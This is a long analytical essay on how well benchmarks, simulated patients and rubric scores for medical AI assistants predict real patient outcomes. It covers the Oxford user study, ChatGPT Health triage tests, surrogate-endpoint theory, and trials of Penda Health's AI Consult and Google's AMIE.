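Regehr and colleagues found in 1998 that overall ratings assessed surgical skills better than checklists did. Fifty-three trainee surgeons operated on models at eight stations, each with two surgeons marking. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating. The overall ratings were more reliable, at 0.85 to 0.89 against 0.79 for the checklist. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training, and adding the overall rating raised this to 71%. Filling in the checklist first did not make the overall rating significantly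 better. But sewing up a model is quite different from talking to a patient, and some of the surgeons marking the trainees may have been able to tell who was senior.

Later research has been more favorable to checklists. Internal medicine trainees took 27 stations over three exams, and at most stations their checklist scores rose with each year of training about as much as their ratings did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hodges and colleagues, because the study compared only trainees with one another. A checklist may track progress quite well while people are learning to be thorough, but stop doing so once they have learned what they can safely leave out. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) similarly concluded in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* that experts interview differently from novices and that the usual OSCE measures weren't designed to reflect this.

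Experienced doctors were therefore scoring badly on lists of everything a good answer might contain long before physicians scored 0.13 on HealthBench.

### What carries over to software

A checklist's faults don't depend on whether the candidate is a student or a program, so they also apply when grading health assistants. The success of the Canadian decision-making cases probably extends to assistants too, which suggests that rubric authors should give more points to decisions that assistants are likely to get wrong and where a mistake would hurt someone, and fewer to general completeness.

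It is less clear that developers should replace rubrics with overall ratings. Overall ratings worked in the study by Regehr and colleagues, where expert surgeons did the grading, but model graders do worse with general criteria than with specific ones.

As an exam candidate, an assistant has an advantage over a doctor because it can sit thousands of stations, while a doctor can sit only so many in a day. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that a fair pass mark for communication would need 10 to 14 cases, not three or four. Sitting thousands would make an assistant's score very consistent, but the Canadian checklist's problem wasn't a lack of consistency.

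The gap between competence and performance should also look different for health assistants. Software doesn't get tired or have a waiting room full of patients, so it is less likely than the Dutch doctors to work less carefully outside the exam. Its performance is more likely to drop because real patients may explain their problems less clearly than an actor who knows the story.

The size of the links between doctors' exam scores and how they treat patients can't carry over to health assistants. Every doctor in the Canadian studies had finished medical school, and most had spent more than a year treating patients under supervision. They also answered to a regulator that could take away their licence. The exam didn't have to measure this training and oversight, because doctors had them whatever their score. AMIE failed to notice a patient moving the wrong knee, and an exam for doctors doesn't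 test for that.

The other difference is in how candidates prepare. A doctor may spend some weeks practising for an OSCE, on top of years spent learning medicine for other reasons. The score can therefore predict how the doctor treats patients, because the same skills help in the exam and in the clinic. A developer can train an assistant on thousands of simulated consultations and reward it directly for its marks. Google designed AMIE's training around conversations like those in its exam. Such training may well teach real skill, but it can also raise the score in ways that don't help patients, and we can't tell from the Canadian figures how much of each to expect.

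To find out, someone would have to repeat the Canadian study with health assistants and compare their scores with what later happened to the people who used them. Even then, there would be far fewer assistants to compare than the thousands of separately trained doctors Tamblyn and colleagues had, and many assistants run on models from the same few companies.

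## Do high scores survive contact with ordinary users?

High scores have so far mostly not carried over to ordinary users. In a large randomized experiment, chatbots tested alone named a relevant illness about 95% of the time, but people who consulted them named a relevant illness in about a third of cases. People who used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use at home did better.

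### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford describe the experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint April 2025; *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults online, in groups that resembled the national population, and paid them £2.25 each. Participants read up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as the subject of his degree, because real patients have to work out for themselves what matters.

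Participants had to choose a health service, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised each of the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors then listed the plausible conditions, and a participant who named any condition on the combined list got credit.

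The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

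| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Right health service** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

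The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined. This implies that no more than about 48% of the control group named one, which is unimpressive but clearly better than the chatbot groups did. The control group was also 1.57 times as likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

The groups did about equally well at choosing a health service. Overall they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Choosing the right service arguably matters more than naming the condition, because someone with bleeding around the brain needs a hospital whether or not they can name the problem. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. But GPT-4o alone was right at least 20 points more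 often than the people who used it, and using it gave them hardly any of that advantage.

People who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. A developer relying on user ratings would have thought the product was working.

The study is limited, much like an exam with actors, because its participants weren't ill. When the chatbot asks where it hurts, a participant can only reread the scenario, not check their own body as a real patient could. Trials in clinics, such as *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), avoid this problem.

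### Where the information got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants named a relevant condition at most half as often as the models did. So participants didn't give the chatbot all the information in the scenario, and their answers often left out relevant conditions it had mentioned.

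Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions like "Could this be related to stress?", and one withheld symptoms on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later.

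The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number to a person in Britain.

In the most alarming example, two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference wasn't arbitrary, because sudden onset is an important clue, but the other symptoms were worrying enough that a good doctor would have asked how the headache started.

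Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were on the list, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A newer benchmark, *CARE-Bench* (2026), describes a similar problem with advice about what to do. In its example, a chatbot answers a vague question about dizziness by giving self-care advice, explaining when to seek urgent care, and asking for more information. Each part is reasonable, but a user without medical training can't easily tell what to do now. The reply might well earn points for all three parts under a HealthBench-style rubric.

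### Exam questions and software patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions, which are much cheaper to run than a study of 1,298 people, could predict where users would struggle. They tested the models on the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores for a scenario's conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

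Simulated patients looked more promising because they at least hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the participants, using a prompt adapted from one Johri and colleagues used to test GPT-4's interviewing. They told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and should use simple language and not make up symptoms. It consulted each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario and answered the same two questions.

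These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. The models alone had named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so performance dropped in these conversations too, but the simulated patients still did far better than real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario and chatbot disagreed.

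Software patients' scores for choosing a service only weakly predicted people's scores. If software patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o or Llama 3 did about 3 points better, and people using Command R+ about 2. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios, and they come from one way of simulating patients. The researchers also added this part of the study after registering their plans. Still, a developer who had tested these chatbots only on software patients would have expected much better results than people got.

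### How software patients differ from real ones

The difference arises partly because a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and is good at summarizing. GPT-4o also knows a lot of medicine, and telling it that it has no medical knowledge can't remove what it knows. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists similar findings from outside medicine, where simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people do and simulated pupils already know things they are supposed to be learning.

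Developers have tried to make simulated patients vaguer. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that produces conversations for training a medical model. The simulator sets in advance whether a patient's first message will give minimal, partial or full information, in proportions based on HealthChat-11K, a collection of real health conversations with chatbots. This seems sensible, though it applies only to the opening message. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) gives some of its simulated patients a poor memory of their own illness or makes them disoriented.

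GPAgentBench-2K had two senior physicians read 32 conversations and judge whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line. Such checks are common, but they can't show that the simulated patients are realistic as a group. A hundred simulated patients could each say only plausible things and still be far more forthcoming than a hundred real ones.

Medical conversations are private, so it is difficult to compare simulated patients directly with real ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares them with human actors, who are also imitating patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the questionnaire answers of simulated psychiatric patients with those of real respondents who had the same total scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, and on other questionnaires. Two people with the same total may have very different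 problems, such as poor sleep and appetite in one and guilt and hopelessness in the other. The simulated patients' answers differed from the real ones in ways that the totals didn't reveal, so a simulator can produce the right number of severely depressed patients even if none of them resembles a real one.

Software patients also cooperate too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites tests of customer-service software in which simulated customers were too cooperative and understated the differences between groups of people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users usually can't abandon the goal in their instructions. In its comparison with real shoppers, the simulation was inaccurate mainly for those who bought nothing. The equivalent in medicine would be a patient who stops answering questions halfway through, or who, like the participant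 in Bangalore, understands the advice to rest but sees no point in it. An assistant that has dealt only with software patients may never have had to persuade one to take its advice.

There is less evidence about emotion. *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for practising end-of-life conversations, reports that most earlier patient simulators treat emotion as secondary. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression behave differently from real people, and that the difference depends on the model and its setup. An assistant's score with calm simulated patients can't show how it would respond to a frightened person, who may forget the question or ask the same thing three times.

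These faults mostly make the test easier, so a bad result with simulated patients is more informative than a good one. An assistant that can't take a history from a cooperative patient will probably do worse with a reluctant one.

### How well does ChatGPT Health judge urgency?

Participants in the Oxford study tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was. A chatbot could correct for that by insisting on urgent care when it is necessary, but only if it recognizes the need. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing its judgement two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

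They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This produced 960 prompts, and ChatGPT Health had to answer each with one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. Half of the cases had a single correct level:

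| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%). It recommended more urgent care than needed in 83 of the 128 responses for patients who could have stayed at home (64.8%), mostly by suggesting an ordinary appointment. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department. In the other half of the cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels, 96.0% of its answers were acceptable.

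The 51.6% rate of missed emergencies received a lot of attention, but it comes from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When the researchers later tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it got all 128 responses right. Including those would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure means much, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that changing details such as the patient's race rarely affected the answers, so the study hadn't really run 960 separate tests.

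Some of the over-triage is also debatable. When a patient with a mild sore throat had tested negative for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always recommended staying at home. Without the test result, it usually recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two to check for strep. The physicians' answer was to stay at home in both cases, but a cautious doctor might agree with the chatbot. Most people at home don't have test results, so they would usually get the more cautious advice.

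The researchers found a more troubling inconsistency with suicidal patients. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal blood tests. Across 14 such cases, the banner appeared in only four, and it appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who hadn't. The main criticism of the study doesn't apply to this finding, because the finding doesn't depend on how the prompt asked for a level of urgency.

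#### Was the test realistic?

OpenAI objected mainly to the study's format. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Medical Economics reports that the company also said that only a limited number of people could use ChatGPT Health so far, and that it is built to ask follow-up questions. The study's prompt had told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

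In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested this objection on five other models. They gave each model the same asthma case 25 times with the four fixed options and 25 times without them. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses with the options and in all 25 without them. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, replacing the exam format with messages like those a patient might type raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

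This is strong evidence that the format can create failures, but weaker evidence that it explains ChatGPT Health's failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access the product, and language models wrote most of their test material. When they used the original study's own prompts, removing the restrictions helped some models and hurt others. ChatGPT Health's original responses also included explanations. For the asthma patient, these described "a moderate asthma flare" or called the attack not clearly life-threatening, so someone who read only the explanation would probably have stayed at home too.

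It is also unclear whether users would have understood the free-text answers. Two language models, both also among those being tested, classified each answer by its main recommendation. They agreed 94.7% of the time, but a person who is short of breath would read less carefully. An answer can recommend the emergency department clearly enough for GPT-5.2 to classify it correctly and still leave a patient unsure, especially if it also explains how to use an inhaler.

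Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient, because real patients leave out information and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can also answer follow-up questions, so they could make the results better or worse. The Oxford conversations give some support to both views. Most of the 16 incomplete opening messages stayed incomplete, but in seven cases the participant later added symptoms, sometimes because the model asked.

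### Are the models too old?

Participants in the Oxford study used chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance and leave open whether better models will help real users. Repeating the study with 2026 models would test this, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

Newer models would probably get more information from people. In OpenAI's own comparison, a panel of physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than doctors to fail to ask for context. That should help when people's opening messages are incomplete, provided they answer the questions.

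It is less clear that newer models would help people use what they are told. The old models, working alone, already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could improve that figure only a little. If participants kept naming a relevant condition half as often as the chatbot mentioned one, even a chatbot that mentioned one in every conversation would get them to only about 50%, roughly the control group's rate. To do much better, a chatbot would have to make the right suggestion stand out, and the long, thorough answers that score well on rubrics may make that harder.

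Models had more room to improve at choosing the right level of care, and results on this task are mixed for newer models tested alone. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models, the latest from about the time of o4-mini, on 45 cases. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models weren't better overall. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 both recognized all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of care for only 42.0% and 45.5% of all cases, mostly because they rated milder cases as more urgent than they were.

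*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems, but no patients read the answers. The models under-triaged less often than those in the earlier studies. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The earlier studies used different cases, so the lower rates don't prove that the models have improved.

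A repeat would also need a new control group. In 2024, few search engines put an AI-written summary above their results. In 2026, people who looked up their symptoms in the usual way would often read a language model's answer too, so the study would partly compare one kind of AI help with another.

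## Is there evidence that better scores mean better patient outcomes?

Nobody appears to have shown that patients do better with an assistant that scores higher on a rubric or in a simulated consultation. The closest evidence is a randomized trial, in Kenyan clinics, of an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes. Physicians judged that the tool had improved diagnoses and treatment plans, but patients' treatment failed about as often with it as without it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

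### What medicine demands of a proxy

Doctors have long had to decide when a proxy can replace an outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice, whose 1989 paper gave the standard definition of a surrogate endpoint, wrote that measuring the real outcome may be "unduly invasive, uncomfortable or expensive" (quoted in *Predictions as Surrogates*, 2025). Developers of health assistants have similar reasons for using rubrics instead of measuring patient outcomes.

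Under Prentice's strict definition, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so two patients with the same surrogate value should have the same prospects, whichever treatment they received.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a proxy failing this test. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many doctors prescribed two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed the extra beats. CAST compared these drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats had stopped or become much rarer when they first tried a drug.

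Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). Most of the additional deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them didn't remove the danger, and the drugs could themselves cause deadly rhythms.

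A proxy can fail even when it correlates perfectly with the outcome. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) cites a 2003 paper on this problem, *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*. As a hypothetical example, suppose the percentage of patients who recover after using an old health assistant is always 50 plus half the answer's score. Its answers average 40 points, so 70% of its patients recover. A new assistant averages 50 points because it mentions more possibilities and warnings, but the extra text makes the main advice harder to find. The recovery percentage is now 40 plus half the score, so only 65% of its patients recover. With either assistant, a higher-scoring answer always means a better chance of recovery, but switching to the new assistant raises the average score by 10 points and lowers the recovery rate by 5 percentage points.

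For this reason, statisticians prefer to check a surrogate across many trials, a method that Marc Buyse and colleagues set out in 2000. Each trial supplies two numbers: the treatment's effect on the surrogate (*a*) and its effect on the outcome (*b*). The statistician plots one point per trial and fits a line:

*b* = α + β*a*

If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome. The line also shows how much a drug has to improve the surrogate before we can expect any benefit to patients.

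Many surrogates have proved unreliable when researchers later measured patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) refers to their "notorious history of failures", citing a 1996 review by Fleming and DeMets. It adds that many drugs given accelerated approval in the US based on a surrogate never gained full approval after trials with clinical endpoints.

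Some researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on the debate over surrogates in clinical trials, where an endpoint that is cheaper to measure may only be correlated with the outcome it replaces. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the method of comparing effects across trials to tests of language-model systems in general.

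Each point on the graph would require a trial that randomly assigned patients to one of two health assistants with different scores and then recorded how the patients fared. Drawing a line would require at least a handful of these trials. Existing studies mostly compare one assistant with no assistant, which can help a clinic decide whether to buy it but can't show whether a higher-scoring assistant would be better.

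### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means the tool has found no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

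Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, using 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that, in the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14.

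Penda also telephoned patients about a week after their visits:

| What patients reported or did | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Went to a pharmacist | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Went to another clinic or hospital on their own | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Made an unplanned return visit to Penda | 6.0% | 6.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. About 60% of patients also did not tell Penda how they felt, so the true figures could be quite different.

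#### Physician-rated error is also a proxy

Counting the errors physicians find in a clinician's notes measures patient care more directly than a HealthBench score does, because the notes describe treatment that a real person received, but it is still a proxy for patient outcomes. The published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone were not feeling better. Most of these errors evidently didn't stop people from recovering within a week, though some may have done harm later or to someone else. For example, unnecessary antibiotics can make bacteria more resistant.

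The physicians also disagreed with one another about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error, well below the 0.77 between model graders and clinicians on the lung cancer benchmark's narrow criteria. Random disagreement doesn't by itself favour either group, so the tool's advantage is probably real, but the disagreement makes its size less certain.

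A more serious worry is that the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. When a note doesn't mention allergies, a physician who reads only the notes can't tell whether the clinician forgot to ask or asked and didn't write it down.

Penda's managers also gave clinicians a target by tracking how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert and showing each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of such visits fell from 35–40% to 20%. Some of that drop must reflect better care, but a clinician can also clear an alert by typing the missing detail into the record.

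The tool looked even better when language models graded the same kind of notes. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while physicians found 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The clinicians had spent weeks working to meet one OpenAI model's criteria before another OpenAI model graded their notes.

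Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of care. Patients who got an inappropriate medicine from Penda were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because the first group had received the medicine they came for. A clinic that judged itself only by how many patients went elsewhere could end up prescribing more unnecessary drugs.

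There are better reasons to think the tool could help some patients a great deal. Two patients in the study died, one in each group, and Penda's reviewers thought following the tool's advice might have prevented both deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. AI Consult was running in the background and produced several red alerts that nobody saw. The other was a baby with a fever and low oxygen, and the tool recommended giving oxygen. The clinician had access to the alerts, but at that early stage they didn't always appear on the screen.

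### The randomized trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult again, this time with treatment failure as the main outcome. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants called the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the groups, decided which cases were treatment failures.

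Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect.

Raw and adjusted results rarely point in opposite directions. They probably do here because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Suppose treatment without the tool fails for 3% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both. The combined failure rate would be 2.3% with the tool and 1.8% without it, even though the tool helped at both clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and the estimates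 for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and could still be chance, is weak evidence. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had one.

The other results differ sharply between how good the notes looked and what happened next. An odds ratio above 1 means something was more likely with AI Consult.

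| Result | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians rated the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Physicians rated the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| Physicians rated the notes comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| Patient with a fever received correct antibiotic treatment | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |
| Adult received a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67–1.08 |
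| Treatment failed within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Patient went into hospital or died | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |

The tool clearly improved the general ratings, but not more specific measures, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient after adjustment, which more than covered the four cents that GPT-4o cost. Still, the results in the remaining rows of the table were weaker than the first three rows would suggest.

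Even the trial's main result, treatment failure, mixes patient outcomes with quality of care. It includes unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death, but also inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses. Hospital admissions and deaths are less open to interpretation, but only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it were admitted or died, which is too few to learn much from.

#### Why so little difference?

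One possibility is that clinicians didn't follow good advice. The six physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%.

Most primary care patients recover anyway, which makes a benefit hard to detect. The AI Consult trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect for any tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 prevented to one caused. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Plotting scores against outcomes with just ten points would take ten such trials, with about 1.4 million people in total. A trial in people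 who often get worse, such as those with poorly controlled asthma, could be much smaller.

Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described seeing a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success. Cases like his are a good reason to keep studying the tool, but we can't know from one clinician's story how often they happen or how often the tool distracts clinicians from something more important.

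Agweyu and colleagues write that better care processes may eventually improve outcomes if established theories about how care affects health are right. That is plausible, but it needs to be justified before care processes can be used as a surrogate for outcomes. The trial found a clear effect on care processes and an uncertain effect on patient outcomes, so it neither confirms nor rules out a link between them.

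The AI Consult trial provides even less evidence about rubric scores. AI Consult was built on GPT-4o, which scored 32 on the original HealthBench, far below current models. But HealthBench grades replies to a chat message, whereas AI Consult checks a clinician's notes using instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. Nobody appears to have published a rubric score for AI Consult, and the trial didn't compare it with a version built on a better model.

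### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE has the opposite problem, with many exam scores but no data on patient outcomes. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes its first test with real patients, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

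A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or asked to end it, but none was stopped. Physicians stepped in to clarify or correct something in three cases. In one, the physician asked more questions to rule out an emergency, and in another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care.

Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, in the top three for 75%, and first for 56%. In the later video exam with actors, AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first 91% of the time. The two studies used different versions of AMIE and different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy drops between simulated and real consultations. But it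 suggests that real patients are harder to diagnose than actors playing scripted cases.

The 90% may also be somewhat too high. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement. The clinicians who saw these patients had been sent AMIE's list beforehand, which could have influenced what they wrote in the records. That influence could explain why AMIE was slightly more accurate for these patients than for those with a confirming test, but untested complaints may simply be easier to diagnose.

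Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. This is a weaker result for AMIE than its exams with actors, where it led on nearly everything. The comparison isn't a fair test of either, because the clinicians could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

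The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE improved patients' outcomes. It was designed to test whether the conversations were safe and workable, and it did so for a fairly select group. The clinic had already judged that these patients didn't need emergency care, and they had to speak English and own a computer. The study also excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints.

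There is no exam score for exactly this system either. Google adapted AMIE for the clinic and, halfway through, switched it to a faster model to reduce delays. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a larger, nationwide randomized study with the US healthcare provider Included Health as still under way. A comparison group would be a big improvement if the study tracks what happens to patients and not just how they rate the conversation.

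### Other trials

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the Kenyan trial one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. At least three other randomized trials of health chatbots came out in 2026, but they address different questions.

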